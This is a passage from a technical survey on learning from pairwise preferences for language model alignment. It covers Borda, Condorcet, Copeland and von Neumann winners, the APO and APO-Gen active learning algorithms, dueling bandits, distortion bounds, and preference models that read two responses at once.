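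The Borda winner is also easier to identify reliably here. With ten actions and 100 comparisons of each pair, c has less than a 1% chance of winning a majority against all nine opponents in the data, because each contest is so close to even. Small errors barely affect the Borda scores, which are about 0.94 for b and 0.51 for c. Unlike a Condorcet winner, a Borda winner always exists, although it may be tied.

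Borda scores also favour answers that few people strongly dislike. In the population behind the ordered table, 45% of people rank A last, but only 5% rank B last. In the colour example, two out of five people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. If a model must give everyone the same answer, B and red are reasonable choices.

The same tendency can make a model bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that some models feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, not only because of explicit safety training. An unusual answer that half the annotators rank first and half rank last has a Borda score of exactly 1/2, so any answer that wins even slightly more than half of its comparisons receives a higher reward.

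## How can a learner find the Condorcet winner in each context?

To find the Condorcet winner instead of the Borda winner, a learner can estimate the preference function directly, without a reward. If it can also choose which pairs to compare, it can avoid pairs whose outcome is already clear from earlier comparisons. The general version of Active Preference Optimization (APO), a method from Das and colleagues, does both. In each round, the learner picks a context and two actions, gets a judge's preference between them, and updates its estimate. It stops after a budget of T comparisons.

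The method assumes that every context has at least a weak Condorcet winner and that the true preference function lies in F, the class of preference functions that the learner searches (realizability).

### One round, step by step

Each round of the general algorithm, called APO-Gen, goes as follows:

1. Find the function f̂ in F that best fits the labels so far, by minimising the sum of (y − f(x, a, b))² over all past comparisons.
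2. Form a confidence set of the functions in F that nearly agree with f̂ on the past comparisons. The squared differences between their predictions and those of f̂ must add up to at most a threshold β.
3. For each context and each pair of remaining actions, compute an uncertainty bonus w(x, a, b), which is the largest difference between the predictions of any two functions in the confidence set.
4. Eliminate action a from context x if some remaining action b clearly beats it, meaning that f̂(x, a, b) + w(x, a, b) is below 1/2.
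5. Drop any context that has only one action left.
6. Ask the judge about the context and pair with the largest bonus.

When the budget runs out, the final policy plays any remaining action in each context.

In the ordered table, A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.95, and A beats C with 0.55. If the estimates are accurate and every bonus is 0.3, the learner eliminates C because its estimated chance of beating B plus the bonus is 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35, which is below 1/2. The comparison with B is enough to eliminate C even though B is not the winner. B stays because its estimated chance of beating A plus the bonus is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75, which is above 1/2. The learner then compares only A with B, and it eliminates B once their bonus falls below 0.05.

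### Why the winner survives

The threshold β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true preference function f* stays in the confidence set in every round. Here δ is a failure probability that the developer chooses. Since f̂ is in the set too, f* and f̂ differ by at most the bonus on every pair. If a* is a winner in context x, then for every other action b,

f̂(x, a*, b) + w(x, a*, b) ≥ f*(x, a*, b) ≥ 1/2,

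so the learner never eliminates a*. If a context has several weak winners, they all survive.

The learner soon eliminates actions that clearly lose to a*. If an action a remains, its estimated probability of beating a* is at least 1/2 minus the bonus w(x, a, a*), and the estimate is off by at most the same bonus. So a beats a* with probability at least 1/2 − 2w(x, a, a*). Once the bonuses are small, any remaining action is therefore nearly as good as the winner.

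The regret R(T) measures how far the final policy falls short of the winner in the worst context. A regret of 0.05 means the winner beats the policy's choice at most 55% of the time in any context.

The argument that the true winner survives elimination requires realizability. Suppose F contains only Bradley–Terry functions, and the learner has compared the three pairs in the ordered table equally often. The least-squares fit gives A a 0.42 chance of beating B. Once the bonus for that pair falls below 0.08, the learner eliminates A, the true winner.

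### What happens on the cyclic table

The learner also relies on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. In the cyclic table, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. A's chance against C is 1/3, so with accurate estimates the learner eliminates A once the bonus for that pair falls below 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The same is true of B against A and of C against B. If all three bonuses fall below 1/6 in the same round, the learner eliminates all three actions and has none left to play.

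If the bonuses fall one at a time, the learner settles on a false winner. Suppose the bonus for A and B falls first. The learner eliminates B, which leaves A and C. C beats A, so the learner eliminates A next, leaving only C. The learner then stops asking about this context, although B would beat C with probability 2/3.

F determines which of these happens. If F has a separate parameter for each pair, comparing a pair lowers only that pair's bonus, so the bonuses tend to fall one at a time. If the functions in F link the pairs, one comparison can lower all three bonuses at once. A developer who sees an empty set knows that something is wrong, but a false winner looks the same as a real one. The developer could detect a false winner by comparing the last remaining action with each eliminated action, which takes K − 1 extra pairs per context.

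### Measuring the size of the class

The guarantee for APO-Gen depends on two measures of F. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

R(T) ≤ √(ln N × d_E / T),

where N is the covering number of F and d_E is its eluder dimension.

The covering number N is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F is within a small distance of one of them on every input. It measures how many meaningfully different preference functions the learner has to tell apart. For a class with d smoothly varying parameters, ln N is roughly d ln T. The threshold β grows with ln N because a larger class contains more functions that could fit the labels by chance.

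A learner that chooses its own comparisons needs more than a small covering number, because functions that agree on all its past queries may still disagree elsewhere. The eluder dimension, d_E, limits how often this can happen. It is the length of the longest list of queries, each a context with two actions, such that for every query some two functions in F nearly agree on all the earlier queries but differ noticeably on that one. Since APO-Gen always chooses the query on which the remaining functions disagree most, large bonuses must become rare after about d_E queries.

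If F has a separate parameter for each pair, the eluder dimension is the number of pairs, because knowing the preference on one pair doesn't help to predict the others. A thousand prompts with ten responses each have 45,000 pairs. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, it would take about 200 billion comparisons for the bound to guarantee a regret of 0.1. A learner could get the same guarantee, with 95% confidence, by comparing every pair 2,900 times, for a total of about 130 million comparisons. The bound is therefore useful only when F has far fewer parameters than there are pairs, so that labels on one prompt help to predict preferences on another.

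The constants are also conservative. With one context, three actions, no links between pairs and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula gives a β of about 90. APO-Gen would then need about 140,000 comparisons of A with B to eliminate B from the ordered table. A standard bound on sampling error shows that about 740 are enough to tell 0.55 from 0.5 with the same confidence.

### What a Bradley–Terry reward saves

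The main version of APO assumes a Bradley–Terry reward that is linear in d known features of the context and action. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood and queries the pair whose feature difference points in the least explored direction. APO has no elimination step, and its final policy averages the weights from all rounds and plays the action with the highest reward under that average.

Its bound depends on κ, which measures how nearly certain the comparisons can be. The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p) at a winning probability of p, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope the model allows. It is 4 if every pair ties and about 101 if the favorite in the most lopsided pair wins with probability 0.99. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, calculate that κ exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5.

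Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, explain why rewards are hard to learn from pairs in which one option almost always wins. Reward gaps of 8 and 10 give nearly equal winning probabilities (0.9997 and 0.99995), so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart.

Ignoring logarithms and the scale of the rewards, the two versions of APO compare as follows when the preferences really are Bradley–Terry:

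| | Main version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | a linear Bradley–Terry reward | a class F and a winner in every context |
| Measures | shortfall in reward | probability above 1/2 |
| Bound | d√(κ/T) | κd/√T |

The general bound is looser by a factor of √κ. Matching the other bound would take κ times as many comparisons, or over 22,000 times as many in the example above. Converting the two bounds to the same units wouldn't close the gap, because a small shortfall in reward implies a shortfall in probability at most a quarter as large.

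The extra κ comes from the eluder dimension, which is of order κ²d for this class. Two Bradley–Terry functions can agree almost perfectly on lopsided pairs and still disagree on close ones, so a learner can see many pairs and still predict the next one badly. The main version avoids part of this dependence on κ by using a property of the logistic curve. The general version doesn't use that property, so it also covers Thurstone's model, where the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest replaces κ. If the favorite wins the most lopsided pair with probability 0.99, this ratio is about 15 for the normal CDF and 25 for the logistic.

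Ben Yahmed and colleagues (2026) remove κ from the main term, but only for learners with a latent reward. They weight each surprise by the slope of the logistic curve at that pair. Their learner is designed to keep the total reward shortfall of the pairs it compares small. As it improves, both actions in a pair approach the best one, so their contest is close to a tie, where the slope is largest. For linear rewards, the total shortfall is of order d√T + κd³. The second term does not grow with T, apart from logarithms, but with ten features and rewards from −5 to 5, it is the larger of the two until T reaches about five trillion. Their algorithm nevertheless had less regret than its competitors in simulations of only 2,000 rounds.

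Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result when the context changes from round to round. Their learner plays the action with the highest estimated reward against a rival that could plausibly be better. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models the reward with a neural network, but its bound still depends on κ. In both papers the learner is given the contexts, whereas APO chooses them.

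### Choosing prompts at random

Developers usually draw prompts at random from a pool. Das and colleagues prove that this can leave a large error in one context. Their proof uses the example described earlier, in which one context out of N differs from the rest. The better action's features minus the other action's are (1, 0) in the ordinary contexts and (−1/2, √3/2) in the odd one. The true reward weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better action's reward is higher by α/2 in every context. With α = 2 ln(N − 1), the better action wins each comparison with probability 1 − 1/N.

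With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, a learner that draws T contexts at random will see only ordinary contexts and only wins for the better action. If the learner limits the weights to length α, maximum likelihood gives (α, 0). These weights rank the actions correctly in the ordinary contexts, but in the odd one they put the worse action ahead by α/2. More labels don't help as long as T is much smaller than N.

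APO needs only two labels here. After the first label, from an ordinary context, the odd context has the least explored feature difference, so APO queries it next. If the better action wins both times, the maximum-likelihood weights equal the true weights, which point midway between the two feature differences.

This advantage appears only under the worst-context measure. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to that measure because it ignores how hard a particular problem is, and because a learner can score perfectly without knowing which of two inferior responses is better. They also object to choosing pairs by uncertainty alone. If the learner knows that a beats b with a probability between 0.6 and 0.95, it knows that a is preferred but is very uncertain by how much. If the probability is between 0.48 and 0.53, the learner is less uncertain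 about its value but doesn't know which response is preferred, so that pair is more worth asking about.

The objection applies fully to the main version of APO and only partly to APO-Gen. When a context has two actions and one clearly loses, APO-Gen eliminates the loser and stops requesting labels for that context, however wide the bonus still is. But it never eliminates either of two actions that tie exactly, so it may keep requesting labels to compare them. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty by the size of the score gap, which directs more labels to close pairs, but their guarantee requires that no pair tie exactly.

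### Experiments with language models

The published experiments test a simplified version of the reward-based APO. Computing APO-Gen's bonuses would require searching a class of functions for every prompt and pair in every round. The simplified version starts from a fixed pool of prompts with two responses each, then repeatedly picks a batch of the most uncertain pairs and updates a linear reward on the language model's features. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the language model on the reward.

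In the first experiment, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. The reward model was more accurate when APO chose 5% of the labels than when 40% were chosen at random. In the second experiment, they used Gemma-2b and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They built the training set mostly from pairs with similar rewards, which they expected to be hard for random selection. In both experiments, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained with random selection about 60% of the time, according to an automatic scorer.

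Neither experiment checked whether a prompt had a Condorcet winner, and a scorer that gives each response one number can't produce a cycle. So the results support choosing comparisons carefully, but they don't test learning without a reward.

Later experiments are less encouraging about active selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model using comparisons, without a separate reward model. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle, but it did help Gemma-2B avoid occasional collapses in general ability. However, their selection rule favours pairs with a large estimated reward gap, which is quite different from APO's rule.

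*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that some earlier dueling bandit methods did worse than random selection when used to build training data. The methods found good responses, but pairs of good responses gave the model too little contrast to learn from.

### How many comparisons one context needs

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* gives upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons a learner needs to find a strict winner in a single context with no links between pairs. These bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

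A learner can find the winner directly by checking that it beats every opponent. If it beats an opponent with probability 1/2 + e, confirming this takes about ln(1/δ)/e² comparisons. For δ = 0.05, checking a winner that beats each of 63 opponents with probability 0.51 would therefore take about 1.9 million comparisons.

The learner can also rule out the rivals by showing that each of them loses to at least one other option. Suppose each of the 63 rivals loses to 31 of the others with probability 0.9. About half of its possible opponents then usually beat it, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to confirm each defeat. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total falls to a few thousand comparisons. The new algorithm searches for such strong opponents and automatically uses whichever approach needs fewer comparisons.

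This shortcut doesn't help with the ordered table. B loses only to A, and by a narrow margin, so finding and confirming that defeat is no easier than checking A directly. Under strong transitivity, the winner is every rival's strongest opponent, so the direct approach is always about as good as any other.

APO-Gen can also use one inferior action to eliminate another, but it chooses comparisons by uncertainty rather than by the strength of the opponent. It can, however, share information between contexts. Without sharing, finding the winners for a thousand prompts would take a thousand times as many comparisons as for one.

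### Preferences that change during learning

All these methods assume that the preference function stays the same while the learner collects labels. But it may change if judges get tired or are replaced by new judges with different tastes. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives an algorithm that works whether the preference matrix is fixed (the stochastic case) or changes arbitrarily from round to round (the adversarial case), and the learner doesn't need to know which case applies. The algorithm still requires the same action to be a Condorcet winner in every round.

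The algorithm is for settings where a judge picks the best of m options. It fills the m places with copies of two actions, so each contest compares a pair. Copies of the same action also compete with each other, which pulls the probability of winning towards 1/2 but never reverses the preference. With two copies each of a and b, for example, a preference of 0.7 for a over b becomes a 0.63 chance that a copy of a wins. An existing algorithm for pairs can then learn from the results.

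Regret here is the average shortfall of the chosen actions against the winner in each round, summed over all rounds. With K actions and T rounds, its expected value is at most 8√(KT) + 2, however the preferences change. For ten actions and a million rounds, this bound averages about 0.025 per round. If the preferences are fixed, a second bound also applies, which grows only with ln T but is larger when the winner's leads are small. With ten actions and a winner that beats each of the others 60% of the time, the second bound is smaller than the first after about 20 million rounds.

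## What counts as best when no action beats all the others?

APO-Gen and similar methods look for a Condorcet winner, so they have no valid target in a context where every action loses to some other action. Four other definitions of "best" still apply there:

- The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the other actions.
- The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other actions.
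- The smallest dominant set is the smallest group of actions in which every member beats every action outside the group.
- The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the actions that beats or ties each of them on average.

With finitely many actions, there is always at least one winner of each kind. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the last three definitions select it, but Borda may not, as the ordered table showed.

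### One cycle, four answers

In the cyclic table, all three majorities have the same size, so every definition treats the three actions alike. The uneven table below has the same cycle but with majorities of different sizes. Each entry is the probability that the row action beats the column action.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

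The Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.55 for C, so A is the Borda winner. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, because each action beats exactly one other. The smallest dominant set contains all three actions, since any smaller group has a member that loses to an action outside it.

The von Neumann winner plays A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. It ties with every action:

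- against A: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
- against B: (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
- against C: (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2

In a cycle of three, each action's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is the winner's probability of being preferred minus the loser's. The margins are 0.2 for B over C, 0.4 for C over A and 0.8 for A over B. Dividing each by their sum, 1.4, gives weights of 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

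C gets four times as much weight as A, the Borda winner, because C beats A, and A's large win over B makes A the most dangerous opponent for a mixture that contains B. If A beat B every time, the weights of A, B and C would become 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8, so A would lose weight by doing better. The weights only ensure that no opponent has an advantage over the mixture, and they don't measure how good each action is.

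### Copeland winners and dominant sets

Zoghi and colleagues chose the Copeland winner as their target because it is a simple extension of the Condorcet winner. Their first algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every probability in the table. It picks an action that could still be a Copeland winner and compares it with an opponent that is likely to rule it out.

For K actions and T comparisons, the regret of this algorithm grows like K² + K ln T, provided there are few Copeland winners and each loses to few actions. Earlier methods that did not assume a Condorcet winner had regret bounds of order K² ln T. A second algorithm, for large K, removes the K² term by estimating each action's Copeland score from contests with random opponents. Both analyses assume that no two actions tie. An action's Copeland score changes by a whole win when its probability of beating another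 action crosses 1/2, so the learner may need many comparisons to settle a close contest whose outcome hardly matters.

The smallest dominant set, which voting theorists call the Smith set, avoids arbitrary choices within a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into ranked groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and its members beat every response in the groups below. The top group is the smallest dominant set. To find it, one can start with a Copeland winner and keep adding any response that beats a member of the group, until none remain.

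This set can be large, and it can include an action that everyone ranks below another. Suppose the three voters behind the cyclic table also rank an action D, each placing it directly below C. The rankings become A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. Now A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the smallest dominant set contains all four actions, even though every voter prefers C to D. The von Neumann winner still mixes A, B and C equally and gives D no weight, because that mixture beats D with probability 2/3.

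The von Neumann winner can also exclude the Copeland winner. Dudík and colleagues construct an example with five actions in which the fourth beats three others and has the highest Borda score, but the von Neumann winner is an even mixture of the first three. The mixture beats the fourth action only about 51.7% of the time. In their search-ranking data, the von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the tables they sampled.

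### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

Suppose two players each choose a distribution over the actions, w and u. Let m(w, u) be the average margin of an action drawn from w against one drawn from u. The first player wants this number to be high, and the second wants it to be low. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

max over w of [min over u of m(w, u)] = min over u of [max over w of m(w, u)].

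The left side is the highest margin that the first player can guarantee. The right side is the lowest margin to which the second player can hold the first. Both sides equal some value v, so the second player can guarantee −v. The two players have the same actions and the same table, so they can guarantee the same amount. Hence v = −v, and v is zero. Some distribution w therefore has a margin of at least zero against every u, including those that always pick one action, which makes w a von Neumann winner.

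The proof uses only one property of f, the complement rule, which makes m(w, u) equal to −m(u, w). Researchers have discovered this distribution several times. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing it and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically. A linear program can compute the distribution from the preference matrix.

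If there is a strict Condorcet winner a*, it receives all the weight. Against a*, the average margin of a distribution w is

−Σ w(b) m(a*, b), summed over all actions b other than a*.

Every m(a*, b) is positive, so this margin is negative if w puts any weight on an action other than a*. A von Neumann winner can't have a negative margin against any action, so it must put all its weight on a*.

### When the winner is a mixture

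The converse also holds if there are no ties. If a von Neumann winner puts all its weight on one action, that action must beat or tie every other action. Without ties, it beats them all, so it is a strict Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues conclude that, without ties, a von Neumann winner mixes actions exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

The mixture then contains at least three actions, because a mixture of two would lose to the better of them. It also uses only actions from the smallest dominant set. Solving the game with just those actions gives a distribution that beats or ties every action inside the set and strictly beats every action outside it. That distribution would therefore beat any mixture that gave weight to an outside action.

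Exact ties allow more than one von Neumann winner. If A and B tie with each other and beat everything else, then A alone, B alone and every mixture of the two are von Neumann winners.

Mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only in a limited sense. With two responses and a 51–49 split, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the majority's choice. In the ordered table, it puts all its probability on A, which 45% of people rank last.

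Even in a cycle, the von Neumann winner needn't give more weight to a response that more users rank first. Suppose 45% of users rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. The margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A, so the von Neumann winner plays A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. It plays B a third as often as C, although 35% of users rank B first and only 20% rank C first.

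### Learning by sparring

When preferences depend on context, Dudík and colleagues define a von Neumann winner over policies as a random mixture of policies from the learner's class that, averaged over contexts, beats or ties every policy in the class. In the example with three equally common types of user, if the class contains only "always A", "always B" and "always C", the von Neumann winner plays each a third of the time.

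Two copies of a standard bandit algorithm can learn such a mixture by playing against each other. In each round, each copy is given the context and picks an action. A judge compares the two actions, and the copy whose action wins receives +1 while the other receives −1. Each copy is designed to earn almost as much as the best single policy would have earned against the same opponent.

This is enough to approach a von Neumann winner. Suppose each copy's average reward is within e of the best policy's, and the first copy's average is r, so the second's is −r. The best policy against the second copy would have earned at least zero, because the second copy's own average mixture would have tied with itself. So r is at least −e. The best policy against the first copy would have earned at most −r + e, so no policy in the class has an advantage of more than 2e over the first copy's average mixture.

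With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret over T rounds is of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and each round's regret is the best policy's average margin against the two chosen actions. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preference matrices.

But each copy needs a separate weight for every policy, which is impractical for a class such as all decision trees of a given size. Dudík and colleagues therefore give two other algorithms that compare random pairs of actions and use an ordinary classification program to search the class. These need modest memory but more comparisons. With ten actions, a million policies and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, sparring takes about 17,000 comparisons to bring the best policy's margin down to 0.1, while comparing random pairs takes about 170,000.

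### Learning by regression

Saha and Krishnamurthy learn the preference function instead of searching a class of policies. Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, works as follows in each round:

1. Observe the context, and use a regression program to predict the margin between every pair of actions.
2. Find a distribution p over the actions that satisfies a condition given below.
3. Draw two actions independently from p and ask the judge to compare them.
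4. Give the result to the regression program, which updates its predictions.

The condition in step 2 is that, for every action i,

(predicted margin of i against p) + 2/(γ p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

The first term prevents any action from having a large predicted advantage over p. The second grows as p(i) shrinks, so the learner keeps trying every action, though it may play an action less often if that action clearly loses to p. The parameter γ controls how much the learner explores, and a suitable p always exists if γ is at least 2K. In the uneven table, once the predictions are accurate, the von Neumann winner meets the condition. All three predicted margins are zero, and the largest second term is 2 × 7/γ = 14/γ, which is below the limit of 15/γ. So the learner doesn't have to eliminate any action, whereas APO-Gen would eventually discard one that belongs in the mixture.

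The measure of success is best-response regret. In each round, an opponent picks the strongest reply for that context, knowing the true preference function and the learner's distribution but not which actions the learner will draw. The regret is the sum of the opponent's average margins over all rounds. It is zero if the learner plays a von Neumann winner in every context.

Hiding the draw from the opponent matters because, in the uneven table, some action has an average margin of at least 0.2 against any pair the learner draws. Regret computed from the drawn actions instead of the distribution would therefore grow by at least 0.2 in every round, no matter how much the learner knew.

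Let Reg be a bound on how much more squared error the regression program makes over T rounds than the best function in its class. If the true preference function is in the class and there are K actions, the best-response regret is at most √(5KT × Reg). The proof bounds the regret in each round by γ/4 times the squared prediction error on the compared pair, plus 5K/γ. Summing over rounds gives γ × Reg/4 + 5KT/γ, and choosing γ to make the two terms equal gives the bound. With ten actions, a million rounds and a Reg of 20, the average regret per round is at most about 0.03.

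Reg is of order ln N for a finite class of N preference functions, and of order d ln(T/d) for linear functions of d features. With one context and no links between pairs, the bound becomes about √(K³T), which is K times worse than the best possible rate. Sparring achieves that best rate.

MinMaxDB depends on realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy left open whether any algorithm could match sparring's regret without that assumption and still run fast on a huge policy class. The usual methods estimate how good every policy is, which can require many comparisons between poor actions when policies are compared with each other.

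### How much average utility each rule can lose

Beating or tying every action measures success in votes, but a developer may care more about how much users benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the rules by average utility. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers a to b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function. The sharpness η measures how reliably users' choices follow their utilities. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but users can have different utilities, so their combined preferences may contain cycles.

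The distortion of a rule is the highest average utility any response could give, divided by the average utility of the response the rule chooses. It is calculated for the population that makes this ratio largest, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the rule's choice might give only half the highest possible average utility.

The von Neumann winner's distortion is η/(2s), where s = 2σ(η) − 1 is the margin for a utility gap of 1. To prove that it is no higher, consider a user who values one response at u and another at v. If u > v, the user's margin for the first response is at most (η/2)(u − v), because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, and at least s(u − v), because the curve flattens as the gap grows. Together, these bounds imply that the margin is at most (η/2)u − sv, whichever response the user values more.

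Let the first response be a draw from the von Neumann winner and the second be the response with the highest average utility. The average margin is at least zero, so η/2 times the von Neumann winner's average utility is at least s times the best average utility. Dividing by s gives the bound that the best average utility is at most η/(2s) times the von Neumann winner's.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison. The upper bound on Borda's distortion is the square of this value, because its proof uses the same inequality twice. For large η, Borda's distortion is therefore at least about η and at most of order η², while the von Neumann winner's is about η/2. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues still gives this range for Borda.

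| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Von Neumann winner's distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

By this measure, the two rules are nearly equivalent when users' choices are noisy, and the difference matters only when users choose almost deterministically. These are also worst cases, so they don't show how much utility either rule loses in a typical population.

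The gap can be much wider if the trained model must stay close to its starting model. Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone values X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but two users in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Because of those two users, Y beats Z slightly more often than X does. If almost every comparison includes Z, a fitted reward will rank Y above X. A model that can hardly ever write Z will then learn to write Y, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of X, whose average is 0.1.

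Gölz and colleagues show that the loss from fitting a reward can grow exponentially with η in such cases. The von Neumann winner's bound doesn't change if its opponents must stay as close to the starting model as it does. Their example of this growth requires the compared responses to come from a distribution very different from the starting model's, and they leave open what happens when the two distributions are the same.

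### Strength of preference

The lower bound on distortion comes from a population in which comparisons don't show how much people care. A small minority values response R at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values R at 0 and every other response at a tiny amount. One can choose the size of the minority so that every pair of responses ties.

With η = 5 and a tiny amount of 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of users. R then has an average utility of about 0.025, and every other response has about 0.010. But each comparison looks like a fair coin toss, so no rule can identify R, even with unlimited data. The minority already chooses R almost every time, so a stronger preference would add almost no votes, while the majority's weak preference shifts many votes slightly the other way.

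This is as much a limitation of the data as of the von Neumann winner. If η is very large, users almost always choose the response they prefer, so their choices no longer show how much they care. The von Neumann winner uses the sizes of majorities, but a 90% majority could consist of people who barely care.

If each user makes two or more comparisons, a rule could in principle find R from the pattern of a user's answers. But the lower bound still applies to any rule that gives a response no more than an equal share of the weight when it loses to all the others. Borda and the von Neumann winner are both such rules. Halpern and colleagues mention that developers could also record how long a user takes to choose, as another signal.

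### Exact copies and near-copies

Adding an exact copy of A to the uneven table changes the choice under two of the rules. The copy ties with A and does as well as A does against B and C.

| | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | A | C |
| Copeland winner | three-way tie | C |
| Smallest dominant set | A, B and C | A, its copy, B and C |
| Von Neumann winner | A 1/7, B 2/7, C 4/7 | A and its copy share 1/7, B 2/7, C 4/7 |

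Adding a copy of A helps C under Borda and Copeland because C beats both A and the copy. Dudík and colleagues consider this sensitivity to copies a serious drawback, since a policy class may contain many policies that behave identically. A's weight in the von Neumann winner can be split between A and the copy in any way without changing the winner's chance of beating each action.

Near-copies are less harmless, because they can affect a maximal lottery however close they are to the original, as Halpern and colleagues note. Suppose a rewording of A does exactly as well as A against B and C but beats A with probability 0.501. The rewording then takes all of A's 1/7 weight, leaving A with zero. This hardly matters to a user, because the two wordings still have a combined weight of 1/7.

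A near-copy matters more when the contest between different answers is close. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and B beats A with probability 0.501, so B gets all the weight. If we add a rewording of A that beats both A and B with probability 0.501, the rewording gets all the weight instead. The two wordings of A differ by only 0.002 in their probability of beating B, but the model now always gives A's answer instead of B's. Any rule that always selects the Condorcet winner has this problem. With many similar responses and few labels, the developer may not know whether such a probability is above or below 1/2.

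### Random answers

A developer may not want a model to choose its answer at random. If the model samples independently from the von Neumann winner in the uneven table, a user who asks twice will get different answers 57% of the time. The guarantee also applies only before the draw. If the model draws C, 60% of people would have preferred B.

In practice, the mixtures may be small. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices from their search data, and the von Neumann winner usually contained one or three rankers. It contained five in fewer than 0.03% of the matrices and never more than five. These results come from simulated search clicks, so they are only a rough guide to mixtures over language model responses.

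If each user must get consistent answers, the developer can draw an action once per user and keep it. The win rates across users stay the same as long as the draw doesn't depend on the user's preferences. If everyone must get the same answer, the developer can instead choose the action whose worst defeat is smallest. In the uneven table this is C, which loses to its strongest opponent 60% of the time, compared with 70% for A and 90% for B.

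Learning more about the users can be better than any of these options, because a single mixture for everyone can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies a developer who knows which of several overlapping groups each user belongs to. The algorithm keeps a distribution over responses for each group, combines the distributions for a user's groups, and updates them after one comparison from that user.

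As the data grow, the algorithm's guarantee for every group approaches the η/(2s) bound, measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

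Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using a Bradley–Terry model to simulate one comparison per person from the ratings. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single mixture learned from the whole population. Because the choices were simulated, the experiment doesn't test whether people actually choose as the model assumes.

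## How are language models trained on general preference functions?

Training a language model without a latent reward takes two steps, like ordinary RLHF. The developer first fits a preference model, a neural network that estimates f(x, a, b), and then uses its output to train the policy. In the second step, the developer usually aims for a von Neumann winner, since one exists for any preference function.

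### Reading two responses at once

The simplest preference model is a language model that takes the prompt and both responses as a single text input and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Munos and colleagues suggest prompting an existing language model to choose the better of two responses and then fine-tuning it on human comparisons.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction for a pair is its true preference probability, regardless of how often that pair appears in the data. A developer can therefore keep the preference model and add new comparisons as the policy changes. A Bradley–Terry reward may have to change even for old responses, because it depends on which responses they are compared with.

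Nothing in such a network guarantees the complement rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that language models process text in order, so swapping the responses can change the prediction. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Averaging over both orders does. If g is the network's raw output, the developer can use

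f(x, a, b) = ½ [g(x, a, b) + 1 − g(x, b, a)].

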